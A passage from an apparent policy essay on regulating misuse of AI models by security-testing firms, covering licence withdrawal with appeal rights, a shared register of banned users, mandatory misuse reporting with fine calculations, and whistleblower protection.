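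A regulator that can withdraw licences could also misuse that power or make mistakes. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. Customers would need the same protection, including a written reason and an appeal. Anthropic has a commercial interest in limiting the government's discretion, but the June directive shows why a company might want such limits.

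Developers could also share a register of people who have lost access for misuse. At present, an analyst whose account OpenAI closes could join another firm and use Claude there, unless the new employer or Anthropic learns of the misuse. US hospitals do something similar for doctors. They report serious disciplinary action to a federal database, and must check it before letting a doctor practise there.

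An error in the register could end someone's career. The users OpenAI removed because of its own verification fault, for example, shouldn't appear on a list of suspected criminals. The register would need to separate proven misuse from administrative removals, delete old entries and let people challenge their own. European data protection law would probably require much of this. An employer could still keep an analyst off the register by letting them resign quietly.

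Mandatory reporting would address that problem more directly. If concealment carried a $2 million fine, the firm in the earlier example would gain financially from hiding an intrusion without damage only if the chance of discovery were below 10%, down from about 17%. In the more serious case, the threshold would fall from 50% to about 36%.

A duty to report misuse could discourage firms from looking for it, since they can't report what they don't know about. If the duty covered every suspicious session, the regulator could also get too many false alarms to handle. A law could limit reports to confirmed access to unauthorised systems and confirmed theft of findings. It could also require a monthly comparison of the firm's log with the developer's, so that the firm can't avoid looking for misuse.

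A fine does little to deter a firm close to bankruptcy, so the law would also need to protect employees who report misuse. The Illinois act protects only employees who work on serious safety risks at AI developers, so it would not help the manager at the testing firm who noticed the landlord's server and feared for her job.
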